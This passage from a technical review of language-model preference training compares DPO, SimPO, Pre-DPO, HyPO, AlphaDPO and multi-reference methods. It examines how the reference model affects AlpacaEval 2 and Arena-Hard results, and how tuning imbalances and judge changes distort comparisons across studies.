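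Starting again from the SFT model gives the pairs different weights from the first step. Suppose the SFT model has a margin of −20 on a pair and β is 0.1. If the first run raised the margin to +5, the second run begins with a weight of σ(2.5) = 0.92. If the first run lowered the margin to −60, because updates from other pairs changed the shared parameters, the weight is σ(−4) = 0.02. Ordinary DPO would begin with a weight of 0.5 in both cases. For the worked pair, whose margin rose from −20 to −10, the starting weight would be 0.73.

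Pre-DPO therefore favours pairs whose margins rose most in the first run, which Pan and colleagues describe as easier for the model to learn. HyPO instead gives extra weight to pairs that the reference ranks wrongly. Pre-DPO and AlphaDPO could reduce the influence of wrong labels, but only if those labels are harder to learn than correct ones.

Pan and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, each in a base version with added SFT and an instruct version. They trained the base versions on UltraFeedback's original responses and the instruct versions on their own responses, ranked by ArmoRM. Each row of the table uses the same starting model and data throughout. The figures are LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last column gives the SimPO-trained reference's own score. The DPO-trained reference is the model in the column headed "DPO with SFT reference".

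| Starting model | Before training | DPO with SFT reference | DPO with DPO-trained reference | DPO with SimPO-trained reference | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 6.1 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 18.1 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 19.0 | 36.3 | 39.3 | 35.0 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 18.6 | 24.8 | 27.4 | 37.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 31.2 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 54.6 | 51.7 |

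In all eight Pre-DPO runs, the policy scored higher than its reference. The gains ranged from 1.1 to 5.0 points and averaged 2.8 for the 3B models and 2.3 for the 7B models. On Arena-Hard, seven of the eight policies beat their references, and the average gain was 2.6 points. Most of the individual gains are within the noise, but chance would rarely produce eight improvements out of eight. Answers did not become much longer.

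The better of two references usually produced the better policy. For the base models, SimPO gave a stronger reference than DPO, and the policies trained with it scored 5.6 and 9.8 points higher. For the Llama instruct model, DPO gave the stronger reference and the better policy. The exception was the Qwen instruct model, whose two references were only half a point apart. HyPO also gained about four points from a SimPO-trained reference.

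However, a much better reference doesn't guarantee a better policy. For the Llama instruct model, the SimPO-trained reference scored 33.8 and the SFT model 19.0. Using the SimPO-trained model as the reference gave 35.0, slightly below the 36.3 that DPO reached with the SFT model. Incompatibility in Liu and colleagues' sense can't explain this result, because the SimPO-trained reference came from the same starting model.

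### Extra training, or a smaller β?

Pre-DPO needs two training runs, so Pan and colleagues compared it with DPO trained for two epochs. On the Llama base model, the second epoch raised the LC win rate from 10.5 to 11.0, while Pre-DPO reached 12.5. On the instruct model, the second epoch lowered the win rate from 36.3 to 35.2, while Pre-DPO reached 39.3. Extra training doesn't seem to explain the gain on the instruct model, but the 1.5-point difference on the base model is too small to rule out that explanation there. The comparison covers only the 3B models and only the DPO-trained reference.

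A smaller effective β is a more serious alternative explanation, but it does not seem to account for the gain. In the ideal case, the second run has the same optimum as a second round of DPO with an updated reference, so the two runs' values of 1/β add up. For the Qwen base model, the best β was 0.005 in the first DPO run and 0.2 in the second, which is equivalent to a single run at about 0.0049. That gives almost the same target as ordinary DPO, so the gain must come from how training approaches the target, consistent with the reweighting argument. For the Llama instruct model, two runs at 0.05 are equivalent to one at 0.025, and the search for plain DPO included values above and below that.

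However, plain DPO did best on both base models at β = 0.005, the smallest value in the search, so an even smaller β might have improved those baselines. Pre-DPO's best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, well inside the search range. They were mostly larger than DPO's, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

Pan and colleagues also measured the gradient weights after training, all at β = 0.01, and found higher averages for Pre-DPO than for DPO. They take this as a sign that the guiding reference makes better use of the data. But a trained policy's margins are usually well above the SFT model's, which makes DPO's weights small. A reference already trained on the same pairs has higher margins, so Pre-DPO's weights would be larger even if its policy were no better.

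To test whether the reference must have trained on the same pairs, Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback into halves A and B and trained an SFT version of Qwen2.5-3B on each.

| Training data | SFT reference | Reference trained on A | Reference trained on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A | 11.6 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Half B | 13.9 | 13.8 | 14.1 |

On each half, the reference trained on that half did better than the one trained on the other half, by 1.0 and 0.3 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that a guiding reference works best on familiar data, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. On half B, neither trained reference clearly improved on the SFT model. A run that continued from the trained model, using it as both starting model and reference, would show whether Pre-DPO benefits from returning to the SFT model or just from the new reference.

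### Deliberately damaging the reference

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* describes an attempt to show that a worse reference model hurts the policy, as it should if a better one helps. The researchers set aside 20%, 30% or 40% of the preference data and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one epoch on its rejected responses. They then used the damaged model as the reference for training on the remaining pairs. The share of pessimistic pairs rose to 53.2%, 56.9% and 60.1%, respectively. With the original model, 45.5% of pairs had violated the paper's slightly stricter condition.

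| Data used for damage | DPO: LC win rate | Constrained preference optimization: LC win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2 | 27.6 |
| 30% | 15.5 | 27.4 |
| 40% | 16.0 | 24.3 |

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reference, because training also started from the damaged model. A model that has learned to imitate rejected answers has to unlearn this before it can improve, whatever Δ_ref is. Clean preference data also fell from 80% to 60% of the total as the damage increased. Starting training from the undamaged model, with the damaged one as reference, would separate these effects.

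Even the size of DPO's decline is uncertain. The paper reports 25.09 for DPO with the undamaged model, but a different GPT-4 model judged that result. The score for constrained preference optimization rose from 26.57 to 33.97 when the judge changed to GPT-4.1, so scores from the two judges are not comparable. The nearest baseline judged by GPT-4.1 is 23.86, for DPO with negative reference margins set to zero. DPO's scores also don't fall steadily beyond the first level of damage, although the paper says that more damage gives worse results.

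The paper calls constrained preference optimization robust to a misaligned reference, but under the same judge its score fell by 6.4 points at the lowest level of damage to the reference and by 9.6 at the highest. It still led DPO by 8 to 12 points, which fits the premature satisfaction argument. The researchers also tracked the share of pairs on which the policy had improved on the reference but still ranked the responses wrongly. This share rose early in training for both methods, then fell much faster for the constrained one. This is useful evidence about how the two losses handle a poor reference, but it reveals little about how much that reference contributed to DPO's low scores.

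### Several references at once

If no single reference is reliable, combining several might cancel some of their errors. *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced MRPO, a method for doing this. In one experiment, a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model each served as the starting model, with the other two as additional references. All models were trained on UltraFeedback and tested on mathematics, general knowledge, common misconceptions and commonsense reasoning. MRPO with two references consistently beat DPO, and MRPO with three did better still. Each comparison used the same starting model, so this is evidence that additional references can help.

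MRPO combines the references through a weighted harmonic mean of their probabilities, which stays close to the lowest of them. This can produce odd margins when the references disagree, because the combined margin may compare one reference's estimate for the preferred response with another's estimate for the rejected one. Suppose one reference gives the preferred and rejected responses log-probabilities of −100 and −120, and another gives −140 and −110. Their margins are +20 and −30. With equal weights, the combined log-probabilities are about −140 and −120, so the combined margin is −20.

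The harmonic mean comes from an approximation to an RLHF objective with several KL penalties. In 2025, Aminian and colleagues derived the exact solution, which uses a geometric mean instead. The normalising constant cancels, so the combined margin is the weighted average of the references' margins, or −5 in this example. Multi-DPO, a simpler alternative, computes a separate DPO loss for each reference and averages the losses.

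Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, object to how MRPO sets the weights. It gives each reference more weight on pairs where its margin is large in either direction, so a confidently wrong model can dominate. They tested four other schemes:

- weighting each reference by its average confidence on held-out pairs;
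- weighting it by its ranking accuracy on held-out pairs;
- weighting it by its confidence on the previous batch of training data;
- choosing one reference per batch, more often if it had improved the policy's accuracy before.

Each run trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe answers. Seven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, including the starting model itself, served as references. The new schemes beat the original MRPO weights on SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback, the original method failed within five batches because of numerical errors.

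On SafeRLHF, ordinary DPO with any one of six of the seven references had a higher ranking accuracy than every mixture of references. The same was true on UltraFeedback, except that Multi-DPO weighted by held-out accuracy came out slightly ahead. The seventh reference, Phi-3-Medium, was the largest at 14 billion parameters and gave the worst result. The other six gave similar results, although their sizes ranged from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. A reference's own ranking accuracy was only weakly correlated with the trained policy's accuracy (0.25 on SafeRLHF and 0.06 on UltraFeedback).

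Wu and Echarghaoui infer that the reference mainly keeps the policy's language coherent, while the preference data provide almost all of the useful signal. They compare the reference's role to ridge regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero to keep them stable without assuming that their true values are zero.

Their choice of β offers a simpler explanation. They used 0.1 in a length-normalised loss, which for two 200-token responses is equivalent to 0.0005 in plain DPO. A reference margin of −20 then changes the argument of σ by only 0.01, so six ordinary references would give nearly identical training runs whatever their quality. To lower a pair's starting weight from 0.5 to 0.4, the gap between the two responses in average log-probability per token would have to differ by about 4 between the reference and the policy, which is a very large difference for two fluent answers. If Phi-3's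 margins were large enough to harm the policy, a technical problem may explain this better than the model's size.

Every mixture could use all seven references, so Phi-3 could affect every result. Wu and Echarghaoui report that Phi-3 was the most confident model and often wrong, and that it received most of the weight under the confidence-based schemes. The best scheme had the most even weights. A mixture without Phi-3 would test whether combining references is generally harmful or whether one bad reference caused the poor results. Wu and Echarghaoui acknowledge that they did not tune β. They measured only ranking accuracy, not whether the policies wrote better answers, so their results don't contradict the gains that Liu and colleagues and Pan and colleagues found with a stronger reference.

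### When the reference lacks a rare behaviour

Cha and Cho (2025) argue in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that a reference needs high recall, meaning that it gives reasonable probability to rare but desirable behaviour. Average quality may therefore be the wrong way to judge a reference. They are concerned about distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, because it tends to preserve common responses and lose rare ones. Developers often distil first and then use the small model as both the starting point and the reference for preference training.

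Cha and Cho describe two obstacles to recovering a lost behaviour. When the policy generates its own training responses, it rarely produces the behaviour, so the preference data hardly contain it. If the behaviour does appear, the penalty discourages the policy from learning it. A response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under the optimal policy, whatever its reward.

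A low probability under the reference model restricts the policy much less than a zero probability does. At β = 0.1, a response that the reference model makes a million times less likely than the usual one needs a reward advantage of only 1.4 to become equally likely under the policy.

Cha and Cho argue that the DPO gradient vanishes when the reference gives the preferred response a very low probability. But at the start of an ordinary run, every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5, whatever the reference probability. The weight shrinks only as the policy's margin rises, so the vanishing gradient they describe is an extreme case of premature satisfaction.

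The first test of the argument used a toy problem with eight clusters of points in a plane, one of which was the target. A model with six clusters represented the original model, and a distilled version had three or four. Over 20 runs per setting, preference training before distillation generally gave higher rewards and more consistent results than the reverse order. This held for DPO and for two reinforcement learning algorithms. A second experiment used SmolLM2 language models. One procedure trained a 360-million-parameter model on preferences and then distilled it into one with 135 million parameters, while the other distilled first. The final models were the same size, and training on preferences first again gave a higher reward.

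Neither experiment changes only the reference. In the language model test, the two procedures also started preference training from different models, one almost three times as large as the other, so greater capacity could explain the result. The target was also a poor test of rare behaviour. Cha and Cho rewarded text to which another distilled model assigned high probability, and they had trained that model on low-temperature samples, which favour the most probable text. Training the small model with the large one as its reference would test recall more directly.

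Recall also matters for the references that worked best in this section. Preference training can reduce the variety of a model's output, and the penalty in a second run then pulls the policy towards that narrower model. Pre-DPO's win rates would not show this loss of variety, because AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard score only one answer per prompt.

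## How the choices compare across studies and model sizes

Almost every alternative to the SFT reference comes with an experiment in which it beats standard DPO. These experiments use the same few models, datasets and benchmarks, so their results can be compared. The three studies that overlap most are by Meng and colleagues, who introduced SimPO, which uses no reference; Wu and colleagues, who introduced AlphaDPO; and Yuan and colleagues, who introduced HyPO. All three compare DPO with SimPO.

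### Sixteen comparisons of DPO and SimPO

The table lists the results by model size. Each cell gives, in order, the LC and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the win rate on Arena-Hard. The first column names the method that the study introduced. "Base" models are pretrained models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves with SFT, and "Instruct" models are the developers' chat versions. "Own" pairs consist of responses from the starting model, ranked by the reward model PairRM or the stronger ArmoRM. The policy-derived method is AlphaDPO in the AlphaDPO study and TR-DPO in the HyPO study. TR-DPO updates the reference during training.

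| Study | Starting model | Pairs | DPO | SimPO | Policy-derived | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Mistral 7B Base | UltraFeedback | 15.1 / 12.5 / 10.4 | 21.5 / 20.8 / 16.6 | – | – |
| HyPO | Mistral 7B Base | UltraFeedback | 22.6 / 18.5 / 7.9 | 27.3 / 25.4 / 11.2 | 24.9 / 21.4 / 9.5 | 32.8 / 29.6 / 13.9 |
| SimPO | Mistral 7B Instruct | Own, PairRM | 26.8 / 24.9 / 16.3 | 32.1 / 34.8 / 21.0 | – | – |
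| AlphaDPO | Mistral 7B Instruct | Own, PairRM | 20.3 / 17.9 / 13.4 | 30.2 / 32.1 / 20.1 | 32.3 / 32.6 / 21.5 | – |
| HyPO | Mistral 7B Instruct | Own, PairRM | 35.1 / 31.4 / 15.4 | 38.4 / 40.0 / 20.5 | 36.5 / 33.7 / 18.2 | 38.9 / 47.9 / 25.2 |
| HyPO | Qwen 2.5 7B | UltraFeedback | 27.9 / 22.4 / 28.8 | 33.7 / 22.2 / 33.8 | – | 38.0 / 30.7 / 36.2 |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B Base | UltraFeedback | 18.2 / 15.5 / 15.9 | 22.0 / 20.3 / 23.4 | – | – |
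| HyPO | Llama 3 8B Base | UltraFeedback | 24.3 / 21.9 / 23.0 | 30.7 / 26.2 / 30.1 | 31.8 / 30.2 / 31.0 | 34.7 / 33.6 / 33.5 |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Own, PairRM | 40.3 / 37.9 / 32.6 | 44.7 / 40.5 / 33.8 | – | – |
| AlphaDPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Own, PairRM | 40.2 / 38.1 / 31.2 | 43.8 / 38.0 / 32.6 | 46.6 / 38.1 / 33.3 | – |
| HyPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Own | 40.9 / 41.3 / 31.5 | 46.0 / 43.1 / 32.1 | 46.7 / 42.7 / 32.5 | 49.5 / 46.2 / 35.2 |
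| SimPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Own, ArmoRM | 48.2 / 47.5 / 35.2 | 53.7 / 47.5 / 36.5 | – | – |
| AlphaDPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Own, ArmoRM | 51.9 / 50.8 / 33.9 | 55.6 / 49.6 / 33.6 | 58.7 / 51.1 / 35.7 | – |
| SimPO | Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Own, ArmoRM | 67.8 / – / 58.9 | 72.4 / 65.9 / 59.1 | – | – |
| AlphaDPO | Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Own, ArmoRM | 70.4 / 66.9 / 58.8 | 72.4 / 65.0 / 57.8 | 73.4 / 66.1 / 60.8 | – |
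| HyPO | Mistral Nemo 12B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 50.4 / 49.2 / 35.5 | 52.1 / 46.4 / 33.9 | – | 55.7 / 54.9 / 38.9 |

SimPO's LC win rate is 1.7 to 9.9 points higher than DPO's in all sixteen rows. The rows are not independent, because the studies share models and data, and Yuan and colleagues reused some of the checkpoints that Meng and colleagues released.

The other two measures give different results, with DPO ahead in five rows on raw win rate and in three on Arena-Hard. In the eight rows where DPO scores below 30 on Arena-Hard, SimPO leads by an average of 5.7 points. In the eight where DPO scores above 30, SimPO's average lead is 0.2 points. Grouping the rows by DPO's score exaggerates this difference a little, because a DPO run that scored low by chance falls in the first group. But the groups also divide by starting model, with Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 Base in the first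 and Llama 3 Instruct, Gemma 2 and Mistral Nemo in the second.

Llama 3 8B appears in both groups, so size can't explain the difference. SimPO leads by more than 7 points on Arena-Hard when training starts from the Base version and by at most 1.4 when it starts from the Instruct version. The Base version also trains on pairs of other models' responses, while the Instruct version trains on pairs of its own. But Mistral 7B Instruct trained on its own responses too, and SimPO still leads there by about 5 to 7 points. The most likely explanation is that a stronger starting model leaves less room for improvement by any method.

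Answer length accounts for some of the pattern, because Arena-Hard's standard win rate doesn't correct for it. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's Arena-Hard answers were 4% to 25% longer than DPO's on the weaker starting models and 5% to 13% shorter on Llama 3 Instruct. Wu and colleagues also report length-controlled win rates, where SimPO leads DPO by 6.1 points on Mistral, by 1.5 and 2.5 on the two Llama datasets, and by 0.5 on Gemma. The correction therefore restores a small lead for SimPO on the stronger models and barely changes its large lead on Mistral.

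### Three scores for the same baseline

DPO on Mistral 7B Instruct has an LC win rate of 20.3 in one study, 26.8 in another and 35.1 in a third. This 14.8-point range is wider than the gap between DPO and any other method within a single row of the table. All three studies used version 0.2 of the model and the preference pairs that Meng and colleagues built for it. They also list the same batch size, number of epochs, learning rate schedule and maximum length.

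The range of settings tried doesn't explain why Yuan and colleagues got the highest score. They searched two values of β (0.01 and 0.1) and two learning rates, and the other two studies searched larger grids that included all four combinations. Yuan and colleagues picked the run with the lowest validation loss, while the other two groups say they report the best performance. Choosing by performance from a larger grid should not lower the score.

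Other methods that all three studies tested on this model help to locate the differences.

| Method | LC: SimPO study | LC: AlphaDPO study | LC: HyPO study | Arena-Hard: SimPO study | Arena-Hard: AlphaDPO study | Arena-Hard: HyPO study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 17.1 | 19.0 | – | 12.6 | 12.9 | – |
| DPO | 26.8 | 20.3 | 35.1 | 16.3 | 13.4 | 15.4 |
| KTO | 24.5 | 19.4 | 35.0 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 17.5 |
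| Contrastive preference optimization | 23.8 | 26.2 | 34.9 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 21.0 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 30.2 | 38.4 | 21.0 | 20.1 | 20.5 |

Between the SimPO and HyPO studies, every method gained 6 to 11 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost up to 1.6 on Arena-Hard. If better training had caused the gain, Arena-Hard scores should have risen too. A difference in how the two groups ran AlpacaEval 2 would better explain the scores. Both groups sampled answers at the same temperature, but Yuan and colleagues used a newer version of the software that generates them, and the prompt format or the judge's behaviour may also have changed. The cause didn't affect every model, since the DPO and SimPO scores on Llama 3 8B Instruct differ by only 0.6 and 1.3 points between the two studies.

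DPO's low score in the AlphaDPO study looks like a training problem. DPO, KTO and R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty, scored 5 to 7 points lower than in the SimPO study, while the starting model and contrastive preference optimization scored about 2 points higher. DPO improved on the starting model by only 1.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.5 on Arena-Hard. DPO, KTO and R-DPO all use the log-ratio between policy and reference, which suggests a poor setting or a fault in the reference. Wu and colleagues mention that updates to the Llama and Mistral models forced them to rerun SimPO, but they don't connect this with DPO's score.

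It is best to compare methods only within a study, and to check that the baseline improved on the starting model. AlphaDPO's largest lead over DPO, 12 points on Mistral, depends on this DPO baseline. Its four gains over SimPO are 2.1, 2.8, 3.1 and 1.0 points, an average of 2.25, although Wu and colleagues describe the average gain over the best baseline as 3 points.

Low baselines also inflate relative improvements. Yuan and colleagues report that HyPO improves on DPO by 41.2% on average. That figure matches the results across their four main settings and three measures, but the average gain is 8.9 points. On Arena-Hard, a rise from 7.9 to 13.9 for Mistral 7B Base is a 76% improvement, while a rise from 31.5 to 35.2 for Llama 3 8B Instruct is a 12% improvement.

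### Does the reference matter less for larger models?

In the AlphaDPO study, SimPO's lead over DPO shrinks from 9.9 points on Mistral 7B to 3.6 on Llama 3 8B and 2.0 on Gemma 2 9B. This is weak evidence that the choice of reference matters less as models grow, because the three models differ far more in quality than in size. Before preference training, their LC win rates were 19.0, 24.0 and 48.7. Different companies also trained them on different data.

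The trend doesn't hold in another study either. Meng and colleagues found leads of 5.3, 4.4 and 4.6 points for the same three models. Most of the apparent decline in the AlphaDPO study comes from its weak DPO baseline on Mistral.

Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, is the largest model in the table. SimPO leads DPO there by 1.7 points in the LC win rate but trails by 2.8 in the raw win rate and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the two methods are best treated as tied. HyPO beats DPO on all three measures, by 5.3, 5.7 and 3.4 points, but these results come from its own developers. Nemo is also a separate pretrained model rather than a larger copy of Mistral 7B, and it has a much higher starting level.

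A test of model size should keep the model family, the data and the tuning the same. In the Pythia experiments, TR-DPO's lead over DPO almost vanished on the larger models, but its developers had tuned it only on the smallest one. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tuned each method at each size, using the same SFT data and UltraFeedback pairs for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. At 3 billion parameters, the confidence intervals of the eight methods overlapped and none was clearly best. At 8 billion, the methods' results differed more clearly, though mainly because of a property other than the reference. If anything, the choice of loss mattered more for the larger model.

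Label quality has a larger effect than model size or the choice between DPO and SimPO. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with ArmoRM as the judge of Llama 3 8B Instruct's own responses, the LC win rate rose by 7.9 points for DPO and 9.0 for SimPO. In the AlphaDPO study, the same change added 11.7 and 11.8 points. Meng and colleagues suggest that a strong SFT model and better data reduce the differences between algorithms. Their results support this for the raw win rate, where SimPO's lead over DPO fell from 2.6 points to zero, but not for the LC win rate, where it grew from 4.4 to 5.5.

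### A comparison with equal tuning

Researchers usually search more settings for their own method than for its rivals. In the SimPO study, DPO had three values of β, while SimPO had twelve combinations of β and γ. In the AlphaDPO study, DPO had three settings and AlphaDPO had twenty-four. Both groups also tried four learning rates for each setting, which makes 12 runs for DPO and 96 for AlphaDPO. If every setting were equally good and each score had an independent error of one point, the best of 96 runs would still score about 0.9 points higher than the best of 12 by chance. This can't explain a lead of five points, but it is a considerable part of a lead of two. A wide search may also find a better setting that a narrow one misses.

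Gorbatovski and colleagues reduced this imbalance. They had no new method to promote in this study, and they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each of eight losses. Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise, meaning they push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. The table shows Arena-Hard win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, grouped by this property and by whether the loss uses the SFT reference. The margins of error are 1.5 to 2.0 points.

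| | SFT reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | DPO 19.0, IPO 19.1 | SimPO 21.5, ORPO 20.9 |
| Pointwise | APO-Zero 17.3, Cal-DPO 15.2, NCA 15.1 | ASFT 13.5 |

Pairwise losses averaged 20.1 and pointwise ones 15.3. The reference made less difference. Pairwise methods without one scored about two points higher than those with one, while the only pointwise method without one scored about two points lower than the other pointwise methods. Gorbatovski and colleagues checked the pairwise advantage by dividing the eight methods into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. On every metric for this model, the split between pairwise and pointwise methods gave the most extreme result, for a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. Mistral 7B showed the same separation.

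SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points in this comparison. On the Base version of Llama 3 8B, trained in much the same way, Meng and colleagues had found a lead of 7.5 points and Yuan and colleagues 7.1. The model version differs slightly, so tuning may not fully explain the change, but one would expect a smaller lead here if DPO had been at a disadvantage in the earlier studies. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the other methods do no better than DPO after tuning. That is slightly too strong, because SimPO and ORPO have the two highest scores in the table, although their margins of error overlap with DPO's.

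Their explanation for the pairwise advantage concerns the average score that a model gives to all responses to a prompt. Pairwise losses ignore this average, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves the loss unchanged. Pointwise losses keep changing the average even on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which may use up capacity that harder pairs need. An easy task leaves capacity to spare, so the pairwise advantage should be smaller. The 3B model's results on summarizing Reddit posts fit this account, since DPO beat the human-written summaries 91.2% of the time, SimPO 91.6%, and six of the other methods at least 87%.

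The study also suggests that ORPO's lack of a reference probably had little to do with its poor results in Meng and colleagues' tests, where it trailed DPO by 6 points on Llama 3 Base and 12 on Llama 3 Instruct. ORPO adds a likelihood term to a reference-free comparison, and Meng and colleagues had kept that term. In the study, ORPO had an LC win rate of 14.8 when trained on UltraFeedback directly from the base model, as its inventors proposed. Starting from an SFT model gave 13.4 with the likelihood term and 24.1 without it, about the same as DPO's 23.4.

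A reference may matter most when the starting model has had little fine-tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained SFT models on between 1% and 100% of a dialogue dataset with about 208,000 examples, then applied each method. With 10% or more of the data, every method reached at least 95% of its full score. With 1% to 5%, the two pairwise methods with a reference, DPO and IPO, did better than SimPO and ORPO. But the researchers reused the settings that had worked best with the full dataset, and DPO's may have transferred better. DPO on Mistral 7B Base improved as β fell, however, which led Meng and colleagues to suspect that keeping a policy close to a weak reference does harm. Both ideas could be right if a weak reference is useful at a small β.

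### How methods do in other researchers' hands

Yuan and colleagues tested TR-DPO as a competitor to HyPO, and it beat DPO in all four settings. Its LC gains over DPO were 2.3 and 1.4 points on the two Mistral models and 7.5 and 5.8 on the two Llama models. These gains are more convincing because a competing group obtained them. They also resolve one doubt about the original Llama results, which used DPO scores from another paper. The doubt about β remains because both methods were tested only at 0.01 and 0.1. TR-DPO trailed SimPO by about 2 points on Mistral and led it by about 1 on Llama, so updating the reference and removing it performed roughly equally well.

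*RainbowPO* combines length normalisation with a mixture of the SFT reference and a constant margin. In the HyPO study, its LC win rates were on average 0.3 points below SimPO's, and its Arena-Hard scores were lower in all four settings. This agrees with RainbowPO's own component study, in which the mixed reference added little and the most important component was length normalisation, which SimPO already uses.

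Few studies test length-normalised DPO, the version that Ai2 chose for *Tulu 3*, so most results showing SimPO ahead of DPO compare it with DPO without length normalisation. When Meng and colleagues tested the length-normalised version, it nearly matched SimPO on one Mistral model but scored far below it on the other.

None of these studies includes a comparable outside test of HyPO. Its advantage over SimPO holds across model families and on HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset, where its LC win rate was 22.3, against 18.6 for SimPO and 16.2 for DPO. But HyPO used a SimPO-trained model as its reference, so it required a second round of preference training that the other methods did not have.

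### Reasoning and safety

DPO and SimPO score nearly the same on tests with fixed answers, which don't depend on a judge's taste. Meng and colleagues ran six such tests on knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics. The two methods' averages differed by 0.1 to 0.6 points on the four main starting models. When ArmoRM labelled the pairs for Llama 3 Instruct, SimPO's average was 1.4 points higher.

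These averages hide large losses in mathematics. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 68.7% to 49.8% with DPO and 50.7% with SimPO. DPO's KL penalty towards the starting model evidently did little to preserve this skill. The model still scored 67.4% with contrastive preference optimization and 64.6% with ORPO, probably because of their likelihood terms. In the HyPO study, however, the same model lost only 1.3 points with DPO and 3.5 with SimPO. Meng and colleagues list the training data, the hyperparameters and a mismatched chat template as possible causes of the larger drops. With Gemma 2 9B, DPO and SimPO left mathematics and general knowledge almost unchanged.

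The learning rate can matter more for mathematics than the reference does. The SimPO version of Llama 3 that scored 53.7 on AlpacaEval 2 was trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and its score on another version of the maths test fell from 78.5 to 57.4. With half that learning rate, the maths score was 77.0, but the AlpacaEval 2 score was only 44.6, below the 48.2 that DPO had reached on the same data. A developer who chooses settings by chat score alone would pick the first model and miss the drop in maths.

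The best evidence on preference training aimed at mathematics comes from Gorbatovski and colleagues, who applied their eight losses to Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Pairwise losses again matched or beat pointwise ones, and using a reference made no consistent difference. The answers are checkable, and the 14B model is the largest policy in any of these comparisons. The results don't show whether the same holds for models many times that size, or for models trained to reason at length before they answer.

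There is very little to compare on safety. UltraFeedback mostly concerns helpfulness, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO doesn't explicitly consider safety or honesty. They see its good scores on TruthfulQA as a hopeful sign, but TruthfulQA doesn't measure whether the model refuses dangerous requests, or whether a reference that already refuses them helps the policy keep refusing them.

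### What the chat benchmarks can and cannot rank

The choice of benchmark can reverse a ranking. In the study by Meng and colleagues, contrastive preference optimization beats SimPO on Arena-Hard by 22.6 to 21.0 with Mistral 7B Instruct, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is 8.3 points lower. Its Arena-Hard answers are also about 50% longer than SimPO's. On MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, DPO and SimPO have identical scores with Llama 3 8B Instruct. Wu and colleagues found that AlphaDPO needs different settings for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, so a developer who tunes for one gives up some performance on the other.

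High AlpacaEval 2 scores also overstate general ability. Gemma 2 9B trained with SimPO scored 72.4, compared with 55.0 for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and 40.5 for Claude 3 Opus. But the SimPO-trained model ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena, where users vote. It had ranked 36th before SimPO training, so users did prefer the new version. Meng and colleagues describe no such test for the DPO version, so the comparison between the two methods relies on GPT-4's judgements.
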